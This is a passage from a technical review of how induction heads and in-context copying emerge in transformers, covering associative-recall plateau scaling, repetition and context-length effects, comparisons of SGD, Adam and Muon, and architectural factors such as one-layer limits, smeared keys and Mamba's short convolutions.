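Finding a token by its content was harder than finding it by its position. In a version with one layer and one head, the wait grew with sequence length $T$ as $T^{0.58}$ when the position was random and only the marker identified the token. It grew as $T^{0.30}$ when the position was fixed, whether or not the marker was present. Doubling the length therefore increased the wait by about 50% in the first case and 23% in the second. Where the data allow positional shortcuts, their advantage grows with context length.

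Associative recall is the task closest to induction. The model reads a list of pairs such as Y I, A X, U R, Z Y, C A, then the query Z, and must answer Y. The pairs are new in every sequence. Zucchet and colleagues define the end of the plateau as the step at which accuracy reaches 5%. Doubling the vocabulary, $N_{\text{tokens}}$, makes the plateau 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs makes it 4.8 times as long.

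Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent for pairs is so high because two attention layers have to become selective together, and each adds roughly one factor of the sequence length. That fits the $N^2$ wait that *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives for a two-layer model. However, Zucchet and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each setting, from three values spanning a factor of ten, and report that large vocabularies and long lists needed smaller rates. Smaller updates may therefore explain part of the growth in the number of training steps.

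For vocabulary, they suggest that the exponent is fairly low because the model has little to compute once it has found the answer, and can pass it along the residual stream almost unchanged. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the data. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) trained transformers to predict the last of four tokens generated by a random grammar with a vocabulary of $V$ symbols. With a dense grammar, the model learned to use the neighbouring token in a time proportional to $V$, and to use the first two tokens in a time proportional to $V^3$. With a sparse grammar, it learned both at once, in a time proportional to $V^{0.44}$. That task doesn't require copying, but the results are a reason not to assume that 0.79 holds for transformers in general.

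### How repetition shortens the wait

If the relevant token occurs $m$ times in a sequence, which Zucchet and colleagues call in-context repetition, uniform attention already gives it $m/T$ of the attention weight, and the wait falls to the order of $T\sqrt d/m$.

Repetition across sequences also helps. Suppose that the relevant token is the same vector in a fraction $p$ of the sequences and random in the rest. The wait is then proportional to

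$$\frac{T\sqrt d}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}$$

With $d = 256$ and $p = 0.1$, the wait is 1.8 times shorter than without repetition. The model quickly learns what to do with the common vector, which makes it useful to attend to the right position. The sharper attention then speeds up learning for all other vectors. By the same formula, repetition shortens the wait only if $p$ exceeds $2/(d+1)$, and smaller amounts slightly lengthen it.

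Zucchet and colleagues found that repeating the query in the context sped up learning of associative recall by up to four times, and drawing the query more often from two particular tokens sped it up by up to two times. They measured both speedups on test sequences without repetition, so the gains carried over to new data. The model could not memorise answers to the more frequent queries, because each sequence paired them with new values. In Chan and colleagues' task, where each class kept its label, repetition across sequences favoured memorising.

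Too much repetition led to a different shortcut. When the query occurs two or more times in the context, its value is usually the most frequent one there, so the model can answer without matching. More repetition always sped up learning on the training data, but with too much, the model did badly on sequences where the query occurred once. In some of these runs, test accuracy began to rise very late in training. Zucchet and colleagues attribute this to the few training sequences without repetition, where matching still helped.

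### Longer contexts: earlier in text, later in recall tasks

The timing law predicts that induction heads form after fewer updates when the context is longer, whereas in associative recall they form after many more updates when the list is longer. Part of this disagreement comes from measuring training in updates rather than tokens. At a batch size of 16, lengthening the context from 64 to 1,024 tokens cuts the law's prediction from 15,600 updates to 2,800, but raises the number of tokens from 16 million to 46 million. Measured in tokens, the law therefore predicts that longer contexts delay formation in ordinary text as well.

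The rest comes from three changes that happen together when a context becomes longer:

| | Ordinary text | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions per update | more, since the loss counts every token | the same, since the loss counts only the answer |
| Useful repetitions | more numerous and more reliable | the same, one matching pair |
| Distractors | more | more |

The first two changes help the circuit form, and the third hinders it. The recall task has only the third, so longer sequences there can only delay formation.

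Repeated pairs are much more frequent in longer contexts. In CC-100, the web text used for most of the fitted models, multiplying the average frequency of repeats by their average reliability gives about one repeated pair per 1,100 tokens in contexts of 16 tokens, one per 80 in contexts of 64, and one per 16 in contexts of 1,024. Models trained on contexts of 16 tokens or fewer formed no induction heads.

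In music too, learning to copy depends on whether the earlier occurrence is in the context. Fathi (2026), in *How Far Back Should a Transformer Look?*, trained small two-layer transformers on folk tunes in which whole sections repeat note for note. About half the runs learned to copy with 96 tokens of context, and all the tested runs did with 192. Predictions improved only once the context was long enough to include the earlier copy of a passage, and overwriting that copy removed the gain. For piano recordings, where exact repeats are rare, extending the context from 6 to 336 tokens lowered the loss by only 9%, compared with 71% for the folk tunes. Fathi did not inspect attention patterns and treats the link to induction heads as an analogy.

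Baherwani and colleagues isolated the effect of distractors by holding the number of tokens per batch fixed. Their models predicted how a row of cells changes over time, where each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Making the row longer adds irrelevant cells without changing this rule. The plateau grew steadily longer as the row did, and with 512 cells no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. When they biased attention towards the three relevant cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every row length.

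They also varied the number of successive states in each sequence. Each sequence followed one of many possible rules, which the model had to infer. Adding states to very short sequences shortened the plateau, because the model had more evidence about the rule, but adding still more lengthened it again. The experiment shows that a longer context can either shorten or lengthen the plateau within a single task. An induction head might respond differently, because the attention patterns in these tasks are positional.

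As a rough estimate for ordinary text, the law predicts 16% fewer updates if the context doubles and the batch halves, keeping the number of tokens per update fixed. Extra repetitions would then slightly outweigh extra distractors. With the exponents from the six settings that had three seeds, the reduction is only 8%, so the two effects may nearly cancel. Nobody seems to have run this comparison directly.

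The balance probably also changes with length. In one series of runs with a batch size of 128, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that the heads formed later at the longest contexts, which went up to 4,096 tokens. They consider it plausible, but have not shown, that the benefits of more tokens and more repetitions level off while retrieval keeps getting harder. If they are right, it would be a mistake to extend the law to the much longer contexts of current language models.

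### What the law leaves out

The constant $e^{13.26}$ reflects the effect of everything that Aoyama and colleagues did not vary. For their own models, they list a learning rate of 0.0005 with a 1% warm-up and cosine decay, and a weight decay of 0.1, but the optimiser is not in the list. Replacing Adam with SGD greatly lengthened the plateau in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, so the constant cannot apply to every optimiser.

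The law has no term for the learning rate either, although changing the rate altered the length of the plateau in Sahasrabudhe's experiments. In the runs used to fit the law, the rate decayed over a fixed billion tokens, so it differed between settings when the heads formed. With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, they formed about 5% of the way through training, when the rate was still near its peak. With batches of 512 sequences, they formed more than 40% of the way through, when the rate had fallen considerably. This may have delayed formation at the largest batch sizes and made the exponent for batch size look smaller.

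The law also omits vocabulary size, because all the models had vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Aoyama and colleagues expected vocabulary size to affect timing, so they used their experiments with a 10,000-token vocabulary only to study whether heads form, not when. The law doesn't account for how repetitive the text is either. They found no significant effect of repetition on timing in their filtering experiment, but it had few runs, and in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments repetition clearly shortened the time to formation.

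The small models trained by Olsson and colleagues, which processed about a million tokens per update, offer a rough check of the law on a different set-up. For contexts of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, the law predicts a phase change at 0.4 to 0.6 billion tokens, but it occurred at 1 to 3 billion. The prediction is too early, though roughly the right order of magnitude. One might expect some error, since the learning rate and text were different.

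The starting weights can also affect when induction heads form. Baherwani and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before training them on web text. These models learned to complete a repeated word earlier than models with random starting weights, even counting the extra tokens. This held across four random starts. None of the models, with or without the artificial data, learned to continue a longer repeated string within 5,000 steps. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that the web text was responsible, because the original Pythia models had trained on a different collection.

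## How SGD, Adam and Muon change the outcome

The gradient gives each weight a direction of change, and the optimiser determines how far the weight moves. On a plateau, the gradients for the unfinished parts of the induction circuit are tiny, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes tiny steps, while Adam and Muon rescale theirs. The choice of optimiser should therefore affect how long the plateau lasts. Good evidence supports this, but most of it comes from circuits other than induction heads.

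### Four update rules

Let $W$ be a weight matrix, $G$ the gradient of the loss on the current batch, and $\eta$ the learning rate. SGD subtracts a multiple of the gradient:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, G$$

Sign descent uses only the sign of each entry, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\eta$:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \mathrm{sign}(G)$$

Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the root of the second:

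$$M \leftarrow \beta_1 M + (1-\beta_1)\,G, \qquad S \leftarrow \beta_2 S + (1-\beta_2)\,G^2, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \frac{M}{\sqrt{S}+\epsilon}$$

These operations apply to each entry separately. $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much weight the averages give to past gradients, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The full version also corrects for the averages starting at zero, and AdamW shrinks every weight a little at each step. If all three constants are zero, the fraction becomes $G/|G|$ and Adam becomes sign descent, so theorists often study sign descent instead.

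Muon, which Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024, treats the matrix as a whole. Any matrix $M$ has a decomposition $M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ contain perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains their strengths, called singular values. Muon applies this to the averaged gradient and sets every nonzero strength to 1:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^{\top}$$

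In practice, a few matrix multiplications approximate this result, and the embeddings and output layer usually still use Adam.

A small example shows how the rules differ:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{sign}(G) = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad UV^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The gradient has strength 4 in the direction (1, 1) and strength 2 in the direction (1, −1). Sign descent moves all four weights equally, but its step has strength 2 in the first direction and 0 in the second. Muon's step has strength 1 in both. If the off-diagonal entries of $G$ were zero, sign descent and Muon would take the same step. Adam thus evens out the step sizes of individual weights, which evens out the strengths of the directions only if the directions line up with the weights.

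### The toy circuit under sign descent

With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$ and three parts of equal strength $s$, gradient descent adds $\eta s^2(1-s^3)$ to each part at every step. Sign descent adds $\eta$ until $s$ reaches 1.

| Starting strength | Gradient descent, rate 0.1 | Sign descent, step 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 1,000 steps | about 1,000 steps |
| 0.001 | about 10,000 steps | about 1,000 steps |

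The two step sizes make the first row equal for both rules, so only the second row is informative. When the circuit starts ten times weaker, gradient descent needs ten times as many steps, while sign descent needs almost the same number as before. A circuit that started exactly on the saddle would stay there under either rule, but sign descent still takes full-size steps near the saddle. Muon behaves like sign descent in this model, because a single number has only one singular value.

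The loss also drops much less abruptly under sign descent. With a starting value of 0.01, the loss takes about 20 steps to fall from 0.45 to 0.05 under gradient descent and about 510 steps under sign descent.

Yet transformers trained with Adam do have long plateaus and sudden drops, including the Omniglot model in the clamping experiments. One reason is noise. Suppose the true gradient of a weight is $g$ and the batch adds normally distributed noise with a much larger standard deviation $\sigma$. The sign is then right only slightly more than half the time, and the average step is about

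$$0.8\,\eta\,\frac{g}{\sigma}$$

which is proportional to the gradient again. On a noisy plateau, sign descent therefore slows down on average much as SGD does. (The noise also jostles the weights at random, which this estimate ignores.) Adam's averaging reduces $\sigma$, and so do larger batches.

The softmax in the attention formula is another reason the loss can drop suddenly even when the weights change steadily. Suppose a head's score for the right token among 1,000 rises steadily from 0 to 10.4 while the other scores stay at 0. The right token gets 3% of the attention a third of the way through, 15% halfway and 97% at the end.

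### Measured waits under SGD and Adam

*The emergence of sparse attention* compares SGD with Adam directly, on the task in which a model must find one relevant token among $T$ and apply a fixed matrix to it. The transformer in this comparison had one layer and one head, so it could not form an induction circuit. Zucchet and colleagues tuned both learning rates by hand and fitted these plateau lengths, in training steps:

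| Optimiser | Length of the plateau | Effect of doubling $T$ | Effect of doubling $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | $6.42\, d^{1.44}\, T^{1.07}$ | 2.1 times longer | 2.7 times longer |
| Adam | $1.45\, d^{1.31}\, T^{0.57}$ | 1.5 times longer | 2.5 times longer |

On the hardest versions of the task, SGD took almost a hundred times as long. According to these fits, the gap grows roughly with the square root of the sequence length.

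The exponent for length under SGD is close to 1, the theoretical value for gradient flow. Adam roughly halves this exponent, so it partly offsets the dilution of attention, as expected if noise limits how well rescaling works. The exponent for dimension is far above the theoretical ½ with either optimiser, so something other than Adam must make real transformers so sensitive to dimension.

Adam may not halve the exponent of the $N^2$ wait in the item–label proof, which also assumes gradient flow. If it did, doubling the number of pairs would only double the wait. But the associative recall task, which does need an induction head, still had an exponent of 2.25 for the number of pairs when models were trained with Adam. Zucchet and colleagues report no SGD runs for that task, so their results don't show whether Adam lowered the exponent.

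Plateaus do not require Adam. When Gopalani and Hu trained their moving-sum model with SGD, the loss still stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. They chose a learning rate of 0.1 because smaller ones typically made the flat period much longer. This effect agrees with gradient flow, but Sahasrabudhe saw the opposite in the noisier selector task. Neither task involves an induction head.

### Why Adam does better than SGD on transformers

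Most explanations of Adam's advantage predate 2025, and they concern the loss of the whole model and not any particular circuit.

An early explanation for Adam's advantage over SGD was that gradients computed on text occasionally contain very large errors, which Adam tolerates better. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, tested this by raising the batch size until each step used the whole dataset, which removes the sampling noise. On language tasks the gap between SGD and Adam did not shrink, and on some of them it grew. With full batches, sign descent with momentum (an average over recent steps) closed most of the gap, but with small batches sign descent could be worse than plain SGD. This fits the calculation above, in which the sign of a gradient is reliable only when the noise is small.

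Orvieto and Gower later put sign-like steps to a harder test in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025). They trained language models with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens, and used 582 full runs in total to tune the methods they compared.

| Method | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 53.6 |
| the same, with large averaged gradient entries capped | 33.4 |
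| sign of the current gradient | 36.8 |
| sign of the averaged gradient | 23.2 |
| Adam | 21.9 |

Taking the sign of an averaged gradient closes 96% of the gap between plain SGD and Adam, though Adam still reaches the same perplexity with three-quarters of the training. Averaging before taking the sign matters a great deal, which again suggests that noise is what limits sign descent.

Another explanation is that common tokens dominate the average gradient, so SGD learns rare ones slowly, while rescaling gives larger steps to the weights that serve rare tokens. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work that found this pattern and reports it again in its own experiments. Names and technical terms are probably among the words that repeat most reliably in text, so learning rare tokens faster might help an induction head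 match them.

The remaining account, also from 2024, is about uneven curvature. SGD has one learning rate for all weights, and the steepest direction limits how large it can be. Sahasrabudhe's plateau illustrates how much this can slow training. Its curvature is 2.8 in the steepest direction and −0.005 in the escape direction. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable at learning rates above $2/2.8 \approx 0.7$. At that rate, a displacement along the escape direction grows by about 0.36% per step, so it needs some 1,300 steps to grow a hundredfold. Adam can go faster if the escape direction involves different weights from the steepest one.

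These accounts are compatible, because a part of the network that serves rare tokens will often also have weak gradients and a flat loss.

### One head at a time, or all together

Rescaling also affects the order in which a network learns. SGD tends to learn the simple or dominant parts of a solution first, which researchers call simplicity bias. This is clearest in a network of two linear layers that starts with small weights. It learns the strongest component of the data first, then escapes another saddle to learn the next, and the wait for a component of strength $s$ is proportional to $1/s$. A simplified Muon without momentum increases all components at the same speed, so it finishes learning the weakest first, and a component of strength $s$ takes time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$.

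*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) proves a similar contrast for attention heads. Each training sequence pairs example inputs $x$ with the numbers $w \cdot x$, using a new hidden vector $w$ for each sequence, and the model has to predict the number for one more input. The model has a single layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. It learns in context, but each input shares a position with its number, so the model needs no previous-token head and forms no induction circuit.

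Each head learns one direction in which the inputs vary. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$, and the head's value, key and query all start with the same strength $v_j$, gradient descent gives

$$\frac{dv_j}{dt} = \lambda_j^2\, v_j^2\,(1 - r_j v_j^3)$$

where $r_j$ approaches $\lambda_j$ as the number of examples grows. This is the toy circuit again, with a different constant for each head. From a start of $\varepsilon$, the plateau lasts about $1/(\lambda_j^2\varepsilon)$. With variances of 2 and 1 and a start of 0.01, one head forms after about 25 units of time and the other after about 100.

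Under simplified Muon, each $v_j$ grows at a constant rate of 1 until it is complete. With long contexts, the two heads finish at about 0.8 and 1.0 time units. These units differ between optimisers, so only the ratios can be compared. The starting strength no longer matters, just as in the toy model.

The proof assumes that each head starts out pointing in its own direction. In simulations, the heads still grew together without exact alignment. When Dragutinović and colleagues gave the model 20 heads for two directions, gradient descent used only as many heads as the task required, while simplified Muon used all 20. All eight second-layer heads in the Omniglot model, which was trained with Adam, also became induction heads, although one would have been enough. Rescaled steps may be part of the reason, though that is a guess.

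Dragutinović and colleagues argue that Adam also loses gradient descent's simplicity bias. Adam must keep some of it, because the Omniglot model still paused at an even split between two labels before it learned to match. Rescaling gradients removes an order of learning caused by differences in gradient size, but it cannot do much when one part of the model gets no useful gradient until another part has formed.

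### What SGD gains by learning in order

In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, showing it only 14 of the 49 combinations. With SGD, the network also got the unseen combinations right. With simplified Muon, it reached the same training loss but memorised the combinations it had seen. A mapping shared by all the combinations receives gradient from each of them, so under gradient descent it grows faster than a mapping used by only one. Simplified Muon removes this advantage by equalising the update.

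An induction head is also a shared solution, because one match-and-copy rule works for many tokens, while a stored association works for only one. By this reasoning, rescaling optimisers should favour memorising in the competition described earlier. At most, they would make induction heads harder to form without preventing them, since the Omniglot model formed its shared circuit under Adam, although its task gave it nothing to memorise.

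In the same paper, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with two heads per layer on a cycle task. Each sequence runs around the numbers 1 to 8 with a fixed skip, so a skip of 2 gives 1, 3, 5, 7, 1 and so on. They trained the model on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and tested it on −2. The model trained with SGD predicted the unseen skip nearly as well as a skip of 2, but the one trained with Muon did badly. The SGD model relied mostly on one head, while the Muon model used both about equally.

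With a skip of −2, the sequence repeats every four numbers, so a model that continued repeats would get nearly all of the 80 tokens right without ever having seen that skip. The model trained with Muon evidently did not do this. However, this is weak evidence about induction heads, because the model's residual vectors had only eight entries, one per number, which left a previous-token head almost no room to write its output.

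SGD's advantage is also fragile. Adam and AdamW failed on the unseen skip as well, and SGD itself failed when the researchers switched to the usual cross-entropy loss or added layer normalisation or MLPs, all of which language models normally have. The best support for the proposed mechanism is that generalisation under Muon improved when the researchers made the weights trainable gradually, head by head. Presenting the data in a gradual order didn't help, and neither did stronger weight decay.

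An earlier paper, *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), proves that sign descent can generalise poorly. In its small attention model, each input contains one informative patch and one patch of strong noise. Sign descent quickly lowers the training loss by fitting the noise, so the test loss stays high. Adam behaved similarly. This is also not an induction task, and the noise is deliberately severe.

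Simplicity bias can also hurt. Dragutinović and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, adding one pixel whose position revealed the answer. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant feature, and the classifier learned to read it better with SGD than with Muon. When the pixel was bright, the classifier trained with SGD relied on the pixel, and Muon did better. Kawata and colleagues' max-sum ratio likewise compares the sizes of two gradient signals, one for a positional shortcut and one for an induction head. An optimiser that evens out such signals might make the threshold less sharp, and the transition was in fact less sharp when Kawata and colleagues trained a full transformer with AdamW.

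### What Muon does better

In natural text, the evidence favours Muon. Wang and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter language model and applied Muon to some of its matrices while leaving the others on Adam. These are the validation losses after 10,000 steps, for the version with standard MLPs:

| Matrices trained with Muon | Loss | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.924 | 0% |
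| queries and keys | 3.893 | 9% |
| values and attention outputs | 3.764 | 45% |
| values, attention outputs and MLPs | 3.586 | 94% |
| all of these | 3.565 | 100% |

Wang and colleagues explain this by treating the value, output and MLP matrices as associative memories, in which each stored fact contributes its own direction. Frequent facts have large singular values in the gradient and rare facts have small ones. Muon sets them all to 1, so the model learns both at the same rate. They tested this on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. All the optimisers learned the people who appeared often well. On the rare ones, Muon did better than Adam, and Adam did better than SGD. In their theory, how evenly Adam learns frequent and rare facts depends on how the facts overlap in the weights, for the reason the two-by-two example illustrates.

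If the pattern in the table carried over to induction heads, Muon would speed up copying (values and outputs) much more than matching (queries and keys). That may not make induction heads form much sooner in a language model, because the Pythia checkpoints that Baherwani and colleagues repaired mainly lacked the right attention patterns, not the ability to copy. However, the loss averages over all kinds of text, so the effect of an induction circuit forming sooner could be hard to see in the loss at step 10,000.

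Better learning of rare facts could hinder the formation of induction heads. In Reddy's account, an induction head forms on Zipfian data because the many rare classes keep the loss high after the model has memorised the common ones. An optimiser that memorises rare classes quickly would lower that loss, removing some of the pressure to form an induction head. Dragutinović and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which GPT-2 models trained with Muon memorised more than those trained with Adam or SGD.

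Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, report results that seem to contradict the cycle task. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 and 354 million parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them with Adam on three sets of instructions. The models pretrained with Muon reached lower perplexity on all three sets than those pretrained with Adam, and were more robust to typing errors. Their internal vectors were also more varied. In the smaller model, the effective rank (roughly, the number of directions the vectors use) was 16 with Muon and 11 with Adam.

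The conflict is smaller than it looks because fine-tuning on new text favours models with many useful features, while the cycle task tests whether a model learned one rule that covers a case absent from its training data. Ruan and colleagues also gave each optimiser the same training budget, not the same final loss, so part of Muon's advantage may be that it had reached a lower loss by the end of pretraining. They left SGD out of the language experiments because it does not train such models effectively, so their natural-text results don't include the comparison in which SGD did best on the cycle task.

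### Induction heads under different optimisers

Few studies appear to directly compare how induction heads form in language models under different optimisers, and none of those above does. The closest evidence comes from *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, where the three components found under plain gradient descent also dominated a standard transformer trained with AdamW. The two optimisers therefore seem to produce much the same circuit, at least when the data offer little else to learn. The comparison does not cover how quickly the circuit forms, and it does not include Muon.

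The evidence on how learning rate and weight decay affect induction heads is indirect. The timing law has no term for either. In the Omniglot experiments, the weight penalty affected how long copying lasted, but this does not show whether it affects when copying starts.

DeepSeek-V4 and other large models use Muon, so findings from models trained with Adam may not describe them well. A useful experiment would train the same small language model on the same text with Adam and with Muon, tune both optimisers, and track prefix matching and copying separately.

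## What the architecture makes possible, easy or unnecessary

An optimiser can find a circuit only if some setting of the weights produces it, and even then training may lead to a different solution. Proofs about representation show which circuits an architecture can implement, but not which ones gradient descent reaches. The evidence on that comes from training networks with altered components.

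### Why one attention layer is not enough

A first-layer head cannot match on the preceding token. A one-layer network might get round this by summarising the whole sequence in one vector and using an MLP to pick out the answer, but Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that it would have to be large.

Their proof uses a puzzle in which Alice holds a string of $k$ bits and Bob holds a number between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must name the bit at that position in the string. Alice does not know Bob's number, so her message has to distinguish all $2^k$ possible strings and needs at least $k$ bits.

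The puzzle can be written as an induction task with the symbols 0, 1 and ?. Each of Alice's bits gets a marker in front of it, which is ? for the bit that Bob wants and 0 for all the others. The sequence then ends with another ?. If Alice holds 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is

0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The symbol after the earlier ? is 0, which is the bit Bob wants. A transformer that solves the induction task therefore also solves Bob's problem.

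If the transformer has only one layer, Bob can run it with little help. He knows all the markers. Alice's bits affect a head's output only through the weighted average of their values and their total attention weight, and Alice can work out both without knowing Bob's number. For $h$ heads, an embedding dimension of $m$ and $p$ bits of precision, this takes a message of order $hmp$ bits. The message needs at least $k$ bits, and the sequence has $n = 2k+1$ symbols, so

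$$h\,m\,p \ge c\,n$$

for some constant $c$. Two layers can do the same task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and a precision of order $\log n$. In this sense, one layer needs an exponentially larger network than two.

The bound is less restrictive for real models than the word "exponentially" suggests. For a layer with 12 heads that each pass on 64 numbers at 16 bits of precision, the product of these three quantities is about 12,000. The one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained were roughly this size and had contexts of 8,192 tokens, so whether the theorem rules out a solution for them depends on the constant in the bound. The theorem also applies only to networks that are right on every sequence, whereas a language model would benefit from a circuit that usually works. Training therefore partly explains why one-layer models fail in practice. Even if a compressed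 summary of the sequence would fit, it would be surprising if gradient descent found it.

### Two layers and longer matches

If the next token depends on the previous $k$ tokens, the circuit has to match all of them in the right order. Several proofs show how a transformer could do this:

| Source | Attention layers | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | 2 | $k$ |
| *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) | 3 | one per layer |
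| *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) | 2 | two in the first layer, one in the second |
| the same paper's main result | 2 | one per layer |

The last construction relies on the MLP between the two attention layers. For $k=2$, the first head averages the two tokens before each position, with weight ¼ on the nearer one and ¾ on the older one. The unequal weights record the order. The MLP then makes the same kind of average for the window that ends at the current token. It removes the oldest token from the head's average, triples what is left and adds the current token with weight ¼. It can isolate the oldest token because that token has more weight than all the others combined.

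Suppose the sequence ends with A B. The MLP's average at the last position is ¾A + ¼B. The first head produces the same average at any earlier position that follows A B, so the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 1. At positions that follow B A, the similarity is 0.6. The second head attends to the positions with the highest similarity and averages their tokens.

However, near misses score almost as high as true matches. After A A, the similarity is 0.95, and the differences shrink quickly for longer matches. With $k=5$ and five different tokens, a position where only the most recent token is wrong still has a similarity of 0.99986. The head would need to multiply its scores by about 34,000 to give that position a hundredth of the attention that a true match gets. The embedding must also have $6S+3$ dimensions for a vocabulary of $S$ tokens, which is about 300,000 for a typical language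 model.

Training can nevertheless find something similar on a small scale. In a two-layer, one-head transformer trained on chains that depend on three previous states, the first layer's attention rose over the three preceding tokens and dropped to zero beyond them, as the construction requires. The learning proof in *What One Cannot, Two Can* covers only $k=1$. In the proof, training adjusts the first layer's positional weights and then a single number in the second layer, with everything else already close to its best setting.

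*Transformers on Markov Data* proves, under an extra assumption, that two layers with one head each cannot match four or more tokens without an MLP. The attention-only models in earlier sections show that matching a single token does not require one.

### Mixing each key with the one before

Sanford and colleagues' proof works because each key depends on one token. If the key of Alice's bit also depended on the marker in front of it, Alice could no longer compute the message without Bob's number. A small change to the attention formula is enough to bring this about, and Olsson and colleagues had already tested it in training. In their "smeared key" models, each head replaces its keys with

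$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

where $s$ is a learned number between 0 and 1, separate for each head. At $s=1$, the head is an ordinary one. When $s$ is near 0, each key describes the preceding token, which is the shift that a previous-token head normally supplies. A single layer can then match the current token against what came before each earlier position, and copy the token it finds.

Apart from the smeared keys, these models had the same proportions and training as the ordinary small models. In-context learning improved sharply in the one-layer smeared-key model, but never did so in the ordinary one-layer model. With two layers, it improved earlier than in the ordinary two-layer model.

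The one-layer model's improvement is better evidence than the coincidence in timing, which could also arise if a model were first learning to make its attention layers work together. A one-layer model has only one attention layer, so coordination between layers cannot explain its improvement. The researchers also changed one thing deliberately, and the result matched the prediction from the induction-head account.

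The change does not isolate induction, since a key that includes the preceding token has other uses. For instance, a head could use it to look for a memorised pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. They conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, so other mechanisms may also contribute in larger networks.

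The earlier onset in two-layer models is consistent with the clamping experiments on Omniglot, where supplying the whole previous-token step sped up learning. A smeared key supplies less than that, since the model still has to learn $s$, but learning one number is easier than aligning one head's output with another head's key matrix.

### Short convolutions and recurrent layers

Several newer architectures include a short convolution, which is much like the smeared key. It replaces each position's vector with a learned weighted sum of that vector and the few before it. Designers often combine it with a state-space layer, a recurrent layer that processes the sequence in order and keeps a fixed-size running state. Mamba is the best-known model of this type.

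Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, compared seven architectures on associative recall, with 32 pairs of tokens in each sequence. They call the first token of a pair the key and the second the value, which are different from the key and value vectors of attention. They tuned the learning rate for each architecture and trained models of five widths. The table gives each architecture's best result, measured as the probability assigned to the right answer.

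| Architecture | Probability of the right answer | Which position held the key's information after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| attention | 100% | the value |
| Based | 98.9% | the value |
| Mamba | 90.3% | the query |
| DeltaNet | 85.3% | the query |
| Hyena | 29.9% | the query |
| BaseConv | 8.5% | hardly learned |
| H3 | 1.8% | hardly learned |

The last column comes from an intervention in which Arora and colleagues replaced the relevant key in the context with another token, so the model could no longer answer correctly. They then restored the original internal vector at one position between the first and second layers. In the attention model, restoring it at the value brought the answer back. The first layer had therefore copied the key to the value's position, as a previous-token head does, and the second layer did the retrieval. In Mamba, restoring the vector at the query was enough,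 so the first layer had usually retrieved the answer already.

Based alternates short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less compute, and it forms an induction circuit in which the convolution replaces the previous-token head. Mamba has a short convolution inside every layer, which normally covers four tokens. When Arora and colleagues reduced it to one token, so that it no longer included the preceding one, Mamba failed at the recall task. With two tokens, recall returned. They also found that the convolution carries the key forward within the layer, while the state-space part only retrieves. Only one Mamba model moved the key to its value's position, though, so the circuit is not exactly the same as the transformer's.

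One Mamba layer can thus do what normally takes a transformer two, for much the same reason as a smeared-key layer can. The convolution isn't sufficient, because Hyena also has one and still did badly. It isn't always necessary either. In a second task, the researchers generated the sequences from a grammar, so a key and its value need not be neighbours. Mamba learned this task without its convolutions by building a two-layer induction mechanism like the attention model's. State-space layers can evidently perform the association step in place of the convolution, at least in that task. Mamba's failure on ordinary recall without convolutions may therefore be a failure to learn the circuit, though the two tasks differ too much to be sure.

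These results describe models at the end of training on about 100,000 sequences, each seen 16 times. An architecture that failed might have succeeded with more data, and the results don't show whether convolutions make induction appear sooner in a language model.

The retrieval half of the circuit is harder for recurrent models. A transformer keeps a vector for every earlier position and can search them once the query arrives, but a recurrent layer has to fit all the pairs into its state before the query shows which one is needed. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) derives how both the state and the embedding must grow with the vocabulary for recall to work. Supplying the preceding token more directly does not remove this limit.

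Induction also seems to build up differently within a text in Mamba than in a transformer. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba needs a longer context before induction appears, and that the effect strengthens as the repetition continues. The evidence is the similarity between recurrent states at matching positions. This suggests that the model has detected the repetition, but it is weak evidence that the model copies the next token.

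### Absolute and relative positions

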